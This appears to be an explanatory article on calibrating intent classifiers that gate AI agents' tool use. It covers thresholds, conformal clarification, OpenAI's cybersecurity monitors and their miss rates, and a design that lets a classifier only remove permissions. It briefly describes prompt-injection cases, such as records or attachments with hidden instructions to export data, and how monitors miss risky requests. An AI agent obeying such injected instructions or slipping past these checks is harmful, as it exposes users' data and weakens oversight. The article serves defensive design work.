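# Intent classifiers for AI agent requests: calibration and robustness to adversarial wording

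## From a request to a label, a score and a decision

An intent classifier is a model or a set of rules that assigns a request to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "read", "summarise", "export" or "delete". Developers first built these classifiers for chatbots and voice assistants. Some now place them in front of AI agents, AI systems that carry out requests by calling tools such as file access, email or a database. The classifier usually gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with the label. The software around the agent uses the label and score to decide whether to act at once, ask the user what they meant, prepare a draft for review, or refuse.

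Sorting requests is useful because an agent's credentials usually allow more than any one request needs. An organisation may let an office agent read, export and delete records because its staff need each of those at some time. These fixed limits, called the static policy, determine what the agent may ever do, but not which of those actions a given request calls for.

### One request, step by step

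Suppose an office agent has permission to read and to export, and a user types "show me this month's records and summarise anything odd". Zhu and Wang (2026) use nearly the same request to explain their design in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. The design has ten intent classes: read, summarise, transform, create, update, delete, export, delegate, admin and unknown. This request should be labelled read and summarise. Those labels let the agent fetch this month's records and work on them, but not change anything or produce a bulk file. The server therefore hides the export tool from the agent's language model, and if the model calls the tool anyway, the call fails.

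A threshold is the score at which a system switches from one decision to another. Zhu and Wang use two thresholds to divide scores into low, medium and high bands, and leave the values to whoever deploys the system. With illustrative thresholds of 0.60 and 0.90, the agent goes ahead at a score of 0.94, since reading and summarising carry little risk. At 0.75, the system sends the action to a draft or to a preflight check, which works out the action's effect before it runs. At 0.45, the system asks the user to clarify. Some rules override the score. The server refuses anything that static policy forbids, and a deletion or an export needs explicit confirmation even at 0.99.

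Another way to get from scores to a decision is to count how many intents remain plausible for a request, as den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) do for chatbots in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*. If only one intent remains, the chatbot proceeds. If a few remain, it asks the user which one they meant. If too many remain for a sensible question, it asks the user to rephrase or passes the conversation to a person.

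Now suppose the classifier labels the request "export". This mistake is plausible because people who want a download also ask to be shown "this month's records". The export tool goes back on the model's list. Zhu and Wang's design allows a tool only if its class is among those assigned to the request, so with "export" as the only label, the agent loses the read tool and can't do what the user asked. The user expects a summary but sees a request to approve an export. If they approve it, the agent may write the whole month's records to a file. A simpler system with no confirmation step would write the file without asking. If one of the records contains a hidden instruction to send the data somewhere, that instruction now matches the label.

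This mistake is a false alarm, a harmless request that the classifier flags as risky. The opposite mistake is a miss, a risky request or attack that the classifier labels low-risk, as when "send me every customer record as a spreadsheet" gets the label "read". How much harm a miss does depends on what the label controls. If it only determines whether a person reviews the request, the spreadsheet goes out with no review. If it also determines which tools the agent has, the agent has no export tool and the request fails.

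### Kinds of action, harmful content and injected instructions

People use the word "classifier" for three different jobs, and results about one are easily mistaken for results about another. An intent classifier names the kind of action that a request asks for. A guard model classifies a prompt or a response as safe or harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests nine guard models and describes the usual procedure, in which the model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and then, if the text is unsafe, picks a category of harm from a list. A prompt-injection detector looks for instructions meant to redirect the agent that are hidden in text it reads, such as a web page or an attachment.

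The correct answers to the three questions come apart quickly:

| Input | Kind of action | Harmful content? | Injected instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me this month's records and summarise anything odd" | read, summarise | no | no |
| "Send the full customer list to my private address" | export | not on its wording | no |
| "Summarise this attachment", where the attachment tells the agent to export all records | summarise | no | yes |
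| "Write a threatening letter to this customer" | create | yes | no |

The customer list request is difficult because a guard model and an injection detector can both correctly pass it, and the company may still lose the list.

The right label for a request can also depend on which agent receives it, so an attack detector won't necessarily get it right. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, give the example of analysing the text of a prompt-injection attack, which is ordinary work for a security agent but out of place for a travel-planning agent. Their benchmark has 887 samples across 35 agents and four classes: benign, out-of-scope, abusive (deliberately putting the agent to another use) and malicious. They measured the classifier's F1 for out-of-scope requests, which combines how many it caught with how often its out-of-scope labels were right.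 F1 was 8% when the classifier had only the agent's raw configuration and 76% when it had a structured profile of the agent's purpose.

Much of the published evidence concerns guard models and injection detectors. It applies to intent classifiers to the extent that they work the same way. They often do, with a model that takes in text, picks a label and gives it a score.

### Where the score comes from

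That number has three common sources, and they behave differently.

The oldest is the softmax output of a trained classifier. The network computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence score:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. With logits of 4 for "read", 2 for "export" and 0 for "delete", the outputs are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the label is "read" with confidence 0.867. This confidence is a rescaled logit, and the formula does not guarantee that it equals the actual chance that "read" is right, so we have to measure whether it works as a probability.

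When the classifier is a language model that writes its label as text, developers usually take the score from the probabilities of the label tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the tokens that stand for labels and renormalise over those:

$$p(y = c_i \mid X) = \frac{e^{z_{V(c_i)}}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_{V(c_j)}}}$$

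$X$ is the request, $c_i$ is a class and $V(c_i)$ is the token that stands for that class. Renormalising discards the probability the model gave to all other tokens. If a model gives "read" a probability of 0.03 and "export" 0.01, with the other 0.96 spread over tokens that are not labels, the renormalised score for "read" is 0.75.

Token probabilities also depend on the text before them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held a model's answers fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt, across five open language models and four question-answering datasets. The mean token score was .149 after a bare question and .732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. They averaged over the tokens of free-text answers and did not renormalise over a set of labels, so the effect may well differ in size for an intent classifier. But I would be surprised if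 it vanished, and a developer who rewrites the classifier's prompt should probably assume that old thresholds no longer apply.

The third source is a number that the model writes in reply to a prompt such as "how likely is it that this label is right, from 0 to 1?". Developers can get it from any language model, including commercial ones that hide their token probabilities, but the number often hardly varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper on a small open model, reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. For Google's Gemma model, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces a good part of the variation in stated confidence to internal activity just after the answer, and the token probabilities do not account for this part.

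A model can therefore have good token scores and poor stated scores, or the reverse. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) ask researchers to say which signal they tested. With a commercial product, even the developer may not know which signal the scores come from. Google's Dialogflow CX returns certainty scores from 0 to 100 for its five most likely intents, which den Hengst and colleagues had to rescale before using them in their tests.

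### Calibration, and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier gives 100 labels with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that were right. A reliability diagram plots the second against the first. A calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence.

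The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the number of predictions overall. Take an invented test of 1,000 requests to the office agent:

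| Requests | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of requests × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.0400 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0625. This seemingly modest error matters at a threshold of 0.90, where the agent acts on the 800 requests in the top row without asking anyone. If the scores were accurate, 24 of those labels would be wrong, but 64 are. The gap in the middle row is three times as large but does less damage, because the system stops for a review there.

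ECE also treats every wrong label the same. Labelling a "read" request "summarise" counts as much as labelling an "export" request "read", although only the second error could send data outside the organisation. The ECE value depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say papers rarely justify that choice.

### Good ranking with bad calibration

A score can be useful without being calibrated if right labels tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right label has a higher score than every wrong one.

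In the invented test, the AUROC is about 0.73. If the three confidence values were changed to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, in the same order, the ranking of the requests would be the same, so the AUROC would stay at 0.73, but the ECE would rise from 0.0625 to 0.1415. With the threshold still at 0.90, the agent would act on all 1,000 requests, including the 154 with wrong labels. Conversely, a classifier that gave every request a confidence of 0.846, its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero but could not pick out a doubtful request.

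In Kim and Kang's results, averaged over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the token score had an ECE of .309 after the bare question and .308 in the original prompt, while its AUROC over the same answers rose from .568 to .757. The score ranked answers much better in the original prompt but was still too poorly calibrated to compare with a fixed threshold, and a reader would need both metrics to see this.

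Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer with labelled examples can move the threshold, or rescale the scores with a method such as temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, but no threshold will help much if the ranking is poor. *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* (2026) separately evaluates how well a confidence signal ranks intent labels and how well a calibration procedure turns that ranking into a rule for accepting a label or deferring.

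### Origins

Intent classification comes from dialogue systems, where a program has to work out whether a caller wants a flight time or a fare. ATIS, the oldest dataset that den Hengst and colleagues use, dates from 1990 and has 26 intents. For a long time, every request in such datasets belonged to one of the classes, which is not true of requests from real users.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in areas such as banking and travel, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries that fit none of the intents, such as "Create a contact labeled mom". Crowd workers wrote the out-of-scope queries in the same style as the rest, so they are hard to recognize by their form.

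The researchers trained BERT, a language model, further on their data and used a threshold on its probability to catch out-of-scope queries, which belong to none of its classes. BERT labelled at least 96% of the in-scope queries correctly, but with the full training set the threshold caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. The best result from any method was 66%, and it required extra out-of-scope examples in training. The queries were short requests to a 2019 chatbot from people who were not trying to fool it, so the results don't measure robustness to adversarial wording. They show that a classifier can be highly accurate on known classes and still confidently label requests that belong to none of them. A chatbot that makes this mistake gives an irrelevant reply, but an agent might take an action.

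The other starting point is the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who found that modern neural networks were typically overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, an older, smaller network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had 16.53%. In their four tests on text, ECE ranged from 0.85% to 8.02%. They suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training reduces the loss by raising the network's confidence.

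*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) later found, however, that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated. Overconfidence is thus common but not inevitable in large networks, so developers need to measure it for the model they use. Model makers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

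### Three views of what the classifier may do

Researchers disagree about how much a system should rely on the label and its score. One view, consistent with the use of intent routing in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), is that a system may act on a label when its calibrated score is high enough, and should otherwise ask the user or hand over to a person. Zhu and Wang would let the classifier only reduce what static policy already permits, using a short-lived server record they call an intent certificate, so a wrong label can never add a permission. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a system can verify whether an action followed the rules but can only estimate whether the user wanted it, because nobody can observe the user's intent, even afterwards.

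## The case for acting on a calibrated score

If a classifier's score is a true probability, the developer can calculate the threshold for acting rather than checking. To do this, the developer first has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A threshold from two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is risky. If the agent acts, it makes a costly mistake only when the request is risky, so the expected cost of acting is $p \cdot C_{\text{miss}}$. If it stops to check, it wastes someone's time only when the request is harmless, so the expected cost of checking is $(1-p) \cdot C_{\text{check}}$. Acting is cheaper when

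$$p \cdot C_{\text{miss}} < (1-p) \cdot C_{\text{check}} \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p < \frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{check}}}$$

If a miss counts as a loss of 50 and a needless check as a loss of 1, the agent should act only when the risk $p$ is below 1/51, or about 2%. At a risk of 1%, the expected loss is 0.50 from acting and 0.99 from checking, so the agent should go ahead. At 5%, the expected loss is 2.50 from acting and 0.95 from checking, so it should stop and check.

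DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) get a slightly different threshold in *Act or Escalate?* because they count the cost of every check, including those that catch something. A check takes up a reviewer's time whatever it finds, so it always costs 1, and the agent should act when the risk is below 1/50. They prove that if the scores are calibrated, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. A threshold also limits the share of accepted requests that are risky. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) show in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* that if the scores are exactly calibrated and an agent accepts only requests with a risk below α, the share of risky requests among those it accepts is at most α.

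The right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless check, so any threshold implies a ratio between the two, whether or not the developer had one in mind. Acting at a confidence of 0.90, as the office agent did earlier, is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a needless check. That ratio may be reasonable for opening the wrong file, but it's hard to defend for deleting a database.

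A calibrated score lets a developer use the same classifier in both cases by changing one constant. If wrongly opening a file is twice as bad as an unnecessary check, the agent can act when the risk of error is below 1/3. If a wrongful deletion is 500 times as bad, the limit is 1/501, or about 0.2%. With a badly calibrated score, the developer would have to search for a new threshold whenever the estimate of how bad each error is changes.

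The $p$ in this rule is the probability of a harmful mistake, which isn't always 1 minus the confidence in the top label. Suppose the classifier gives one request 0.60 for "read", 0.39 for "summarise" and 0.01 for "export". Nearly all the doubt is between two harmless classes, so the risk is only 1%. Another request gets 0.97 for "read" and 0.03 for "export". The classifier is much more confident in its top label here, but the risk is 3%, and at a cost ratio of 50 to 1 only this second request needs checking. A developer using the rule should therefore add up the probabilities of the risky classes and test whether that sum is calibrated, which an ECE computed on the top label doesn't do.

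The costs are the weakest input. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the costs of an error and a review are known and fixed, but acknowledge that in practice both may be uncertain or depend on context. If the developer sets the cost of a miss at 50 when it is really 500, the threshold is about ten times too high, however good the classifier is.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the classifier labels a group of requests low-risk with confidence 0.985, but only 92% of them are. The reported risk is 1.5%, which is under the 2% limit, so the agent acts. At that risk, acting has the lower expected loss, at 0.015 × 50 = 0.75 against 0.985 for checking. But the real risk is 8%, so the expected loss is 0.08 × 50 = 4 for acting and 0.92 for checking. Over 1,000 such requests, the agent lets through 80 risky ones where the developer expected 15.

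The gap between confidence and accuracy here is 6.5 percentage points, about the same size as the ECE in the previous section's invented test. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a classifier overstates its accuracy by a constant $\mu$, a threshold of $\tau$ on the reported score works like a threshold of $\tau - \mu$ on the real accuracy. With their threshold of 0.98 and a $\mu$ of 0.065, the agent acts whenever the real accuracy is at least 0.915. Expected cost rises as $\mu$ moves away from zero in either direction.

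An underconfident classifier causes needless checks, each of which adds at most 1 to the total loss, while an overconfident one causes misses, which add 50 each. A developer who can't tell which way the scores are off should therefore probably set the threshold on the cautious side.

Noticing the problem at this end of the scale also takes a lot of data. If a classifier makes two errors on 100 test requests, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. The agent should act on the request if the rate is near the bottom of that range, but check first if it is near the top.

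A developer could instead let the agent's own language model weigh the consequences of a mistake against the burden of escalating to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. Each model predicted the human decision, then either implemented its prediction or escalated. In most runs it also saw a hint about how accurate such a prediction would be. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly implementing at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano, from the same family, at about 91%. Neither threshold was wrong, because these runs didn't specify how bad a mistake or an escalation would be. But a developer who leaves the decision to the model would get that model's threshold without having chosen it.

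The models were then told that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so they should answer only when their chance of being right is above 75%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the share of cost-optimal decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length before deciding. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation raised the share to at least 98% on every dataset, including one left out of training.

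That near-perfect result depended on the hint. Without it, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic on it. As a result, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right at the 4-to-1 cost ratio. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that can gather information at a cost before they answer. Without explicit probabilities, a prompted agent looked things up almost every time, whatever the cost. On one task, a reasoning model given the probabilities came close to the best possible decisions.

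These tasks involved prediction and information gathering, not intent labelling, so the percentages don't carry over to an intent classifier, though the division of labour probably does. The cost calculation takes one line of code, and the difficult part is supplying a probability reliable enough to use in it.

### Repairing the scores

A developer can correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the classifier. Liu and colleagues compare three corrections that work on its output. All three require the model's probabilities or logits, which many closed products don't expose.

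Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p}(y = c_i \mid X) = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities together and lowers the confidence, while a $T$ below 1 does the opposite. The developer picks the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled requests. This penalty grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right label. For the logits of 4, 2 and 0 from the previous section, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "read" from 0.867 to 0.665, and raises "export" from 0.117 to 0.245 and "delete" from 0.016 to 0.090. Temperature scaling never changes the label, because the order of the classes stays the same, but it can change what the agent does, because the combined probability of "export" and "delete" rises from 13% to 33%.

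The correction can be large. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) describes a trigger that estimates whether a user needs help. Its fitted temperature $T$ of about 3.27 reduces a raw score of 0.98 to 0.77. The trigger used a threshold of 0.5, but the exact value mattered little, since the average F1 stayed between 70.4 and 73.1 for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. Small errors matter much more at a threshold of 0.98, where an error of two points can double the risk or remove it.

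Temperature scaling adjusts every score with a single constant, so it can't correct errors that point in different directions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but under individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. If an intent classifier were underconfident about reads and overconfident about exports, temperature scaling would make calibration worse for one of them.

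Contextual calibration tackles a different fault, a leaning towards some labels that comes from the prompt and not from the request. The developer runs the classifier with its usual instructions but an empty request, such as a single space or "N/A". The probabilities that come back serve as an estimate of the leaning, and the developer divides by them:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid X) \propto \frac{p(y \mid X)}{p(y \mid \text{empty})}$$

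The $\propto$ sign means that the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. This takes one extra run of the model and no labelled data or user requests.

Contextual calibration can change the label. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard, a guard model from Meta, rates a single space 75.5% safe. Suppose it rates a prompt 70% safe and 30% unsafe. Dividing those probabilities by 0.755 and 0.245, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, gives 43% safe and 57% unsafe. The correction is larger for WildGuard, another guard model, which rates a space 99.5% safe. A prompt it rated 95% safe becomes 91% unsafe.

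A blank prompt is harmless, so a guard model that labels it safe may be correct. The method would treat that preference as bias, because it assumes that an empty input has no right answer. The problem is worse for an intent classifier with an "unknown" class, because "unknown" is the right label for an empty request. If the classifier gives "unknown" a probability of 0.97 on an empty request and splits the rest among the real classes, the correction will inflate every real class on every later request. The agent would start assigning intents to requests whose intent is unclear. A developer could avoid this by leaving "unknown" out of the correction.

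Batch calibration estimates the leaning from real requests. The developer collects $M$ of them, without labels, averages the classifier's probabilities for each class, and subtracts the average on the log scale:

$$\log \hat{p}(y \mid X) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log b_y, \qquad b_y = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i)$$

After rescaling, batch calibration also amounts to dividing by an estimate of the leaning, and it can also change the label. Its estimate is each class's average score, which may be high because people often ask for that class. Say 90% of the office agent's requests are reads, and the averages are 0.90 for "read" and 0.10 for "export". A request with 0.85 for "read" and 0.15 for "export" comes out at 0.39 and 0.61, so the agent now treats an ordinary read as an export. Liu and colleagues suspect that uneven label proportions like these explain why batch calibration did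 worse than contextual calibration on most of their guard models for prompt classification.

Temperature scaling is thus the safest of the three methods for a developer who has labelled requests from the agent's real use. The other two are mainly for developers without such data. None of the three fully corrected the calibration of the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Asking the user when several intents remain

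Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification, the chatbot framework by den Hengst and colleagues, can reach a decision without calibrated scores. It uses conformal prediction to turn the scores into a set of plausible intents. The developer picks an error level α, and the set then contains the true intent for at least a fraction 1 − α of requests, provided that the requests in use resemble those the developer tested on.

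The developer needs $n$ labelled requests that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each of them, the system computes how badly the classifier did, as 1 minus the softmax probability of the true intent. It sorts these $n$ numbers from low to high and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat{q}$. For a new request $X$, it keeps every intent whose own number is no higher than the cut-off:

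$$\mathcal{C}(X) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat{f}(X)_y \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

Here $\hat{f}(X)_y$ is the softmax probability of intent $y$. Take 99 labelled requests and an α of 0.10. The position is then 90, and if the 90th number is 0.80, the set keeps every intent with a probability of at least 0.20. Suppose the office agent has three intents and may offer the user at most two options:

| Request | read | export | delete | Set | Response |
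|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me this month's records" | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | read | act |
| "Get me this month's records" | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | read, export | ask which one |
| "Sort out the old records" | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.41 | read, export, delete | ask to rephrase |

For "Sort out the old records", a system that simply followed the top label would have started deleting.

Den Hengst and colleagues allow up to seven options, a limit based on research into how much people can hold in mind. A language model, Vicuna-7B, generates the question from a prompt containing a few examples, the user's request and the intents in the set. For "can i redeem my points for flights", the set contained "redeem rewards" and "rewards balance", and the model generated a question about whether the user wanted to check their balance or redeem their rewards.

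The 1 − α guarantee covers the prediction set but not the question the model writes from it. When a customer asked how long a transfer would take, the set included "transfer timing", the obvious answer, but the question offered only "pending, not updated or not received". Den Hengst and colleagues say they didn't study the quality of the questions thoroughly, and they suggest fixed templates as an alternative. Templates sound stiffer, but they always list the options in the set. They also keep the user's text out of the prompt, which removes an opening for prompt injection and seems to justify the stiffer wording for an agent.

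The framework was tested on seven datasets, with two classifiers on the banking data, for a total of eight settings. The second classifier on the banking data was Google's Dialogflow CX, which scores only five intents, so the limit there was four options. A model similar to BERT classified the requests from a Dutch bank, and BERT classified the rest.

| Dataset (number of intents) | Target | True intent in set | Only one intent left | Options per question | Rejected as too ambiguous |
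|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID, insurance (175) | 98% | 98% | 87% | 3.01 | 3% |
| ATIS, flights (26) | 99% | 99% | 98% | 2.54 | 0% |
| B77, banking (77) | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.84 | 4% |
| B77 with Dialogflow CX | 90% | 91% | 66% | 2.63 | 2% |
| CLINC150, in-scope only (150) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.66 | 0% |
| HWU64, voice assistant (64) | 95% | 95% | 82% | 2.81 | 1% |
| Dutch bank, real customers (61) | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.46 | 11% |
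| MTOD, voice assistant (12) | 99% | 99% | 100% | none asked | 0% |

The framework met its target in every setting, and its questions were short. Den Hengst and colleagues conclude that it beat their simpler baselines on every measure in six of the eight settings, but their results are slightly less favourable. One baseline accepts every intent that scores above 1 − α and offers the top five if none do. In three settings, this baseline met the target and returned a single intent more often than the framework did. However, its questions were longer, and it rejected 27% of requests with Dialogflow CX.

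The Dutch bank's requests are probably the best guide to what an agent would receive, and the framework was much less convenient on them. Even with a target of only 90%, it could act immediately on a quarter of the requests and asked a question about roughly two-thirds. An office worker might tolerate questions that often for exports, but probably not for every file they want to read.

Conformal prediction doesn't account for how harmful each error is, so it treats wrongly leaving "delete" out of a set the same as wrongly leaving out "read". The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If deletions make up 1% of requests, the sets could omit "delete" every time the user wants it and still reach 99% coverage. A developer who cares about rare, risky actions would have to check the coverage of those classes separately.

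The framework has no separate detector for out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the intents, so den Hengst and colleagues count a request as out-of-scope whenever the framework rejects it as too ambiguous. On CLINC150 with its out-of-scope queries put back, this gave an F1 of only 0.07, so the system must have answered or asked a clarifying question about nearly all of those queries. When they chose α and the maximum set size using known out-of-scope examples, F1 rose to 0.91. On the banking data, with flight queries as the out-of-scope examples, it rose from 0.76 to 0.90. These settings would also make the system ask more and longer questions about ordinary requests.

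### Products that send risky requests elsewhere

OpenAI already uses classifiers to determine how its products handle requests, though the classes are levels of cybersecurity risk, not kinds of action such as reading or exporting. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for OpenAI's coding agent. A fast classifier first checks whether a prompt or response is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies it as low-risk, high-risk but possibly legitimate, or harmful. OpenAI uses the result to block content, send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and track accounts that often trigger the monitor.

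Sending a request to a weaker model justifies a lower threshold than more disruptive checks, because a user with a harmless request still gets an answer. If rerouting a harmless request carries a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, and a miss still carries a loss of 50, the system minimizes expected loss by rerouting at any risk above about 0.2%. This assumes that the weaker model can do little harm with the requests that really are risky.

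The system card gives some error rates. OpenAI set the fast classifier's threshold so that it catches at least 90% of cybersecurity content, and doesn't report how much of what it flags is something else. For the reasoning model, it reports recall, the share of risky items that the model caught, and precision, the share of its flags that were right:

| Reasoning model, tested on difficult examples | Recall | Precision |
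|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Assistant responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On user prompts, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the risky ones, and almost two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. OpenAI chose hard examples, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases between high and low risk. Performance on everyday traffic is presumably better, but the card gives no figures for it. OpenAI says it accepts low precision in return for high recall, which makes sense if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. It doesn't publish how much worse it considers a miss to be, or say whether the monitor's scores are calibrated.

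OpenAI's other descriptions of these safeguards contain no error rates. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, an undated page for developers, says that flagged GPT-5.3-Codex requests go to GPT-5.2, that this should affect "a very small portion of traffic", and that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work. For GPT-5.6, an undated help page says that OpenAI runs an additional automated check on flagged requests and may let the user retry with a faster, less capable model. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the check can apply to all its requests, including those unrelated to security. The decision then depends on the user's history as well as the request, which a threshold on a single score doesn't capture.

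In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since February, for example with classifiers that work on the model's internal activations. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore be out of date.

OpenAI is stricter with customers who use its cybersecurity models through the API. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, they get errors or temporarily lose access, and an organisation that doesn't identify its individual users to OpenAI can lose access as a whole. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page, which sets out these rules, also advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare every proposed tool call with the approved scope before it runs, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to approve, enforce separate limits on files and network access, and prevent the agent from acting if the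 review system is unavailable.

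## The case for letting the classifier only reduce permissions

A threshold based on the losses that different errors cause keeps the average loss low, provided the scores are calibrated. Zhu and Wang assume instead that the classifier will sometimes be wrong, perhaps because of an attacker, so they allow its output only to remove permissions.

When the classifier can only reduce permissions, a label that is too broad leaves the agent with tools the request doesn't need, but only ones the static policy already allowed. The worst case for security is therefore the same as having no classifier, as long as nobody has loosened the static policy because they were relying on the classifier.

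The rule also means that an attacker gains nothing by disguising an export as a read, because the label "read" takes the export tool away. The attacker has to either get "export" into the certificate, which triggers a confirmation, or do the damage within a class that the user actually asked for.

### What the certificate records

The server writes an intent certificate for each request, using fixed rules, a language model or a mixture of the two. "Intent" here means what the user's message expresses, so the certificate makes no claim about what the user privately wanted. Zhu and Wang give an example for a request to summarise a week of records:

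| Field | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and request hash | a name for the record and a fingerprint of the message, so that the certificate fits no other request |
| Bindings | the user, application, key, workspace, session and message it belongs to |
| Versions | the static policy and tool list in force when the server issued it |
| Allowed classes | summarise, read |
| Denied classes | create, update, delete, export, admin |
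| Resource limits | records dated 10 to 17 June 2026 |
| Effect limits | low risk at most, no export, no changes |
| Confidence | 0.86 |
| Maximum outcome | execute |
| Lifecycle | active, expires five minutes after issue |
| Source and audit digest | a hybrid classifier, and a hash that ties the certificate to the log |

The prototype that they tested has most of these fields but lacks the version numbers and the bindings to a workspace, session and message.

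Each of the ten classes comes with a default range of permitted effects:

| Class | What it permits |
|---|---|
| read | reading within limits, with no changes, and no bulk export unless the user asks for one |
| summarise | reading and condensing, with no writing, exporting or deleting |
| transform | computation only, with any write held as a draft |
| create | a narrow draft, executed at once only if the risk is low and static policy allows it |
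| update | a draft that changes only the named record |
| delete | a draft or preflight check for named targets, with no wildcards |
| export | a reviewed export with limits on rows, dates or resources |
| delegate | a reviewed action with limits on the recipient and scope |
| admin | strong review, with the tools hidden unless the user explicitly asks |
| unknown | a minimal set of tools, a question to the user, or drafts only |

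### From certificate to tool call

The server uses the certificate twice. Before the agent's language model plans anything, the server starts from the tools that static policy allows and removes those that the certificate doesn't cover. When the model later proposes a call, the server checks five things:

1. The certificate allows the tool's class.
2. The call touches only resources within the limits.
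3. Its date range and number of items don't exceed what the user asked for.
4. The risk of its effect fits the certificate's review mode.
5. It involves no denied class.

The second check is necessary because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the agent needs the create tool, and hiding other tools won't stop it from entering 2,350. In a small scripted test, hiding tools alone let through 2 of 7 unsafe actions, while the call check alone let through none. But the call check left every unneeded high-risk tool visible to the model, so Zhu and Wang use both.

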